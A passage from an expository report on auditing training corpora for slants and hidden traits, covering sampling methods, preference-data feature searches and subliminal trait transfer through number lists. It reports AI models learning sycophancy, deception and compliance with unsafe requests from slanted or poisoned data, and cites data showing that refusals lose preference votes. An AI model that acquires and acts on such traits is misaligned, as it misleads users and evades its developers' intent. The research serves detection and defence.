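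The two versions must differ in only one respect, which is hard to achieve. A name can suggest ethnicity and class as well as gender, and the size of the effect can depend on the wording. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women in hiring by 2.8 to 5.1 points, depending on how the application indicated gender. Rewriting an answer to add one feature can also change its style in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by having a model rewrite each answer twice, first to add a feature such as jargon and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so both versions had the rewriting model's style.

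Matched pairs test the generator, and the corpus may contain few prompts like those in the test. A slant in how the generator treats politicians' proposals matters little for training if only 50 examples in the corpus discuss them. The result is also no longer valid once someone changes the generator's prompts or model.

### Deciding what counts as even

All these calculations compare the corpus with an expected share, which a specification rarely gives. It may require balanced advice on deposits without setting how often that advice should favour the tenant. If the law favours the tenant in most of the scenarios, an even split would itself be a slant. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only for a systematic difference in decisions, and leave people to judge whether the difference is wrong. For example, QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke better Spanish, which might be reasonable for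 some of the jobs.

Human preference is one possible baseline. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature, and used the human rate rather than 50% as the target for a model. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and commercial models used as judges about 75% to 85% of the time. A sample of 100 pairs is enough to detect a gap that wide, but it gives the human rate a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether a lean of two points is too much. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 9,600 pairs.

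Another option is to compare the corpus with a reference corpus. Both shares must then be estimated, so telling 52% from 50% takes about 9,800 examples from each corpus. The result also depends heavily on the choice of reference. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) had a model label the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each of several preference datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a set of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The same corpus could therefore look too solemn or too jokey, depending on the reference dataset.

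A second generator that answers the same prompts is a better reference, because the topics are identical and the answers form matched pairs. But the comparison won't reveal a slant that both models share, such as a lean towards landlords, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

So people have to choose the baseline, and they should write it down before counting. Otherwise, whatever share they find in the corpus will probably seem reasonable.

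### Following up a single violation

Ecologists use adaptive cluster sampling to survey rare plants that grow in patches. When a randomly chosen plot contains the plant, they also search the neighbouring plots, and continue outwards until they reach plots without the plant. In a corpus, an example's neighbours are the examples with the same topic, template or subtype.

Suppose that a random sample of 3,000 includes one of the 400 slanted answers about deposits, and a reviewer flags it. Tracing the other 399 takes about 13 hours. The reviewer then weights the whole patch of 400 by its chance of discovery, because simply adding the 399 to the count would inflate the violation rate to 12% (400 violations in 3,399 readings). A sample of 3,000 has an 11.3% chance of including at least one of the 400, so the patch counts as 400/0.113, or about 3,500 violations. That is 0.035% of the corpus, almost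 the same as the estimate from the first violation alone, 1 in 3,000.

The follow-up therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate of the overall rate. That estimate is much too high here and would be zero in the 89% of samples that miss the patch. But the follow-up does show that every answer about deposits slants the same way, which matters far more to the developer.

If the reviewer approves that first mild violation, the search never starts, so reviewers could follow up anything that seems odd, even if it breaks no clause. Reading 20 neighbours for each of 30 odd examples takes 20 hours, on top of the 100 hours for the sample itself.

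### Searching for slants nobody has named

A corpus can lean in ways that no one thought to list. Software can propose thousands of candidate features and check each against the labels, but some will look important by luck. If a program tests 10,000 features that have no real effect on 5,000 pairs, the most extreme one will typically appear to win about 53% or 47% of the time. The developer can avoid being misled by searching one half of the corpus and confirming the results on the other:

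1. Divide the corpus at random into two halves.
2. Search the first half by any method, including people browsing, and choose the 100 most promising features.
3. Write down how to record each feature and which way it should lean.
4. Test only those 100 on a random sample from the second half, with a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests.

Confirming a lean of 52% then takes about 11,700 pairs. Testing all 10,000 features on one sample would take about 18,300, so the saving in pairs is fairly small. More importantly, researchers don't have to track how many ideas they tried in the first half. But once they have looked at results from the second half, they can't use it to confirm new ideas.

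Movva and colleagues searched seven preference datasets for such features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the difference between two answers using 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. They gave a model five pairs in which a feature was strong and had it describe the feature in words. Another model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the team kept only descriptions whose match to the feature was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. They then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

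On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, the winning answer was unsafe. When the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, a reward model trained on the modified data chose the safe answer 46% of the time on a safety test, up from 9%. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

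Other slants need interpretation. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Most raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and judging by the pairs of answers, they seem to have disliked mentions of sustainability because these had nothing to do with the question. A model trained on their choices might still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

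Finding no slant doesn't show that a dataset is balanced. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looked for telltale features in six parts of RewardBench 2, a collection of preferences for testing reward models. In one part, it tested 95 candidates and found none that were significant. That part may have no surface pattern, or it may have one that the program's vocabulary can't express. Similarly, the features that Movva and colleagues found captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn from the same labels, and the rest remained unidentified.

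### Checking discoveries against a trained model

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ran a similar search on Dolci, an open dataset for training chatbots. They looked for types of prompt where the winning answers had a particular feature unusually often. They calculated each effect separately in two halves of the data and kept those that had the same direction in both. They then trained a model with eight billion parameters to see whether it learned what they had predicted.

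That check is much weaker than the confirmation test above. A feature with no effect has a 50% chance of showing the same direction of effect twice, so about 5,000 of 10,000 such features would pass. The training run is better evidence. For features measured across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the model changed. They accounted for 58% for features tied to one kind of prompt, perhaps because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. In the corpus of 10 million examples, 0.1% would still be 10,000 prompts.

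The team found slants such as flattery in answers to physics questions and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects. The preference data also taught the model to comply with some unsafe requests, and the model did worse on safety tests after training on it. Slants were harder to remove than to find. The team filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, but the model still produced more of it after training. They found many more similar examples in data from an earlier training stage. A developer should therefore search everything the model will train on, not only the newest corpus.

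### Predicting the effect without training

Training a model to test every draft of a corpus takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result with less. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues run the model on the examples before training it on them, and average its internal activity at each example's last token. They scale this average and add it to the model's activity while it answers test questions. If the data favours Ronald Reagan, the altered model should name him more often.

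| Favourite named by Qwen3-14B | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training. It was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York City. The researchers tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result, but a developer who didn't yet know the outcome couldn't tell which factor was best. They haven't tried the method on slanted data mixed with ordinary data. It seems useful for deciding which topics to investigate, but not for concluding that a corpus has no slants.

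Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, have a model read the data instead. They built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. Each question is whether training a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour, and by more than harmless training would.

Their forecaster has an auditing model sample about 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and report any corrupting patterns. Another step scores how consistently the data pushes towards a given misbehaviour and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how common the misbehaviour was in earlier training runs and how often the model showed it before training.

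The team tested it on held-out datasets and on the five most capable models, which they had also held out. It reached an AUROC of 0.801, meaning that it gave a case that led to misbehaviour a higher probability than one that didn't about 80% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and leading models that only read 100 examples and made a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Reading the data can evidently reveal a good deal about its effects, but asking a strong model for a forecast isn't enough.

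The forecasts' benefit for cleaning data is less certain. Chen and colleagues used them to filter 1,000 ordinary chat examples. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the filtered data showed the smallest increase in misbehaviour, or tied for the smallest, but deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked as well. In longer open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 without filtering, a difference within the margin of error.

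The auditor also has the same sampling problem as human reviewers. If 0.1% of the examples in a corpus are slanted, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one. The datasets in the benchmark were small, and those with planted misbehaviour contained a lot of it, at least 10% when the team mixed it into ordinary data. The forecaster's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on 10 million examples with a few hundred slanted ones.

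### Training a small model first

A trial run requires no prediction. The developer trains a small model on the corpus, or on a random part of it, and an identical model on comparison data, then asks both models the same questions, preferably in matched pairs. The comparison is essential because training can shift a model's preference even when the data has no relevant slant, as happened with New York City. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

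If the small model acquires a slant, the developer has good reason to investigate the corpus, but the larger model may acquire one even if the small model doesn't. Chen and colleagues gave some forecasters the results of weaker models trained on the same data, and these forecasters did worse than the one that relied on the auditor's report. Hidden traits also pass most readily between models with the same starting weights, so a small model from another family might not acquire a trait that the final model would. Feng and colleagues found with number lists that the amount of data matters too, so a trial on a small part of the corpus could miss a trait that the whole corpus would pass on.

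Hu and colleagues found that a dataset can contain a trait even if the model trained on it shows no sign of having learned it, which is a more basic reason for caution. Both Llama models they tested showed almost no effect after training on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for one animal. Yet the team could identify the animal from the same lists, and the Llama models acquired the preference when the team changed the training method. A trial run with one training method therefore can't rule out an effect under another.

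### Recovering and locating hidden traits

Hu and colleagues recover a trait by looking for the instruction that would best explain the data. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust a block of numbers, placed where a system prompt would go, until the model predicts the examples as well as possible. They then ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and keep the sentences that fit the data best. On number lists from teacher models told to love a certain animal, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the animal, including one that began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

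The method also worked on real preference pairs that a model had selected because they fit an instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. For most of the models tested, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that exposed the trait, while randomly chosen pairs nearly always gave bland prompts. When the team mixed slanted number lists with neutral ones, the method began to succeed at about the point where the data began to change the student's behaviour. It was much less reliable when the team had given the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt.

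Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for a teacher model's trait in the weights of models trained on its data. The teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers train a separate copy of the same model on each. The tasks need different skills, so learning them should change the copies by different amounts, but a trait of the teacher should change all the copies in much the same way. The researchers therefore look for a weight change that is large on average and varies little between copies, in effect dividing the average by the variance.

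They tried this with ten tasks, including number lists, maths problems and news summaries. To test each task, they estimated the trait from the other nine. Removing the estimated change eliminated the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Exaggerating the change made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a person could identify the trait without guessing it beforehand.

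The experiments cover only one seven-billion-parameter model and a few animal preferences. The method also always finds some shared change, even when there is no unwanted trait, so people have to interpret the result. A developer could train a separate copy of the model on each group of clauses in an alignment corpus, but the result would be harder to interpret. All the groups are meant to teach the same character, so that character would be the most consistent change, and an unwanted trait that came with it might be difficult to separate.

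Once someone has named a trait, data attribution can in principle find the examples responsible for it. It estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour from the model's gradients, which show how training on that example would change the weights. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on number lists, using three models with three animals each.

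The best method worked well only in some cases. For a model that learned to love dogs, training on the highest-scoring 30% of lists produced the full effect, and training only on low-scoring lists removed it. The same model gave a weaker result for elephants. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the method ranked whole lists no better than chance. Ignoring individual high-scoring tokens during training was more reliable, but the researchers couldn't explain why results varied so much. A developer who discovers a hidden trait may therefore do better to regenerate the affected data with an unrelated model than to search for the examples that carry it.
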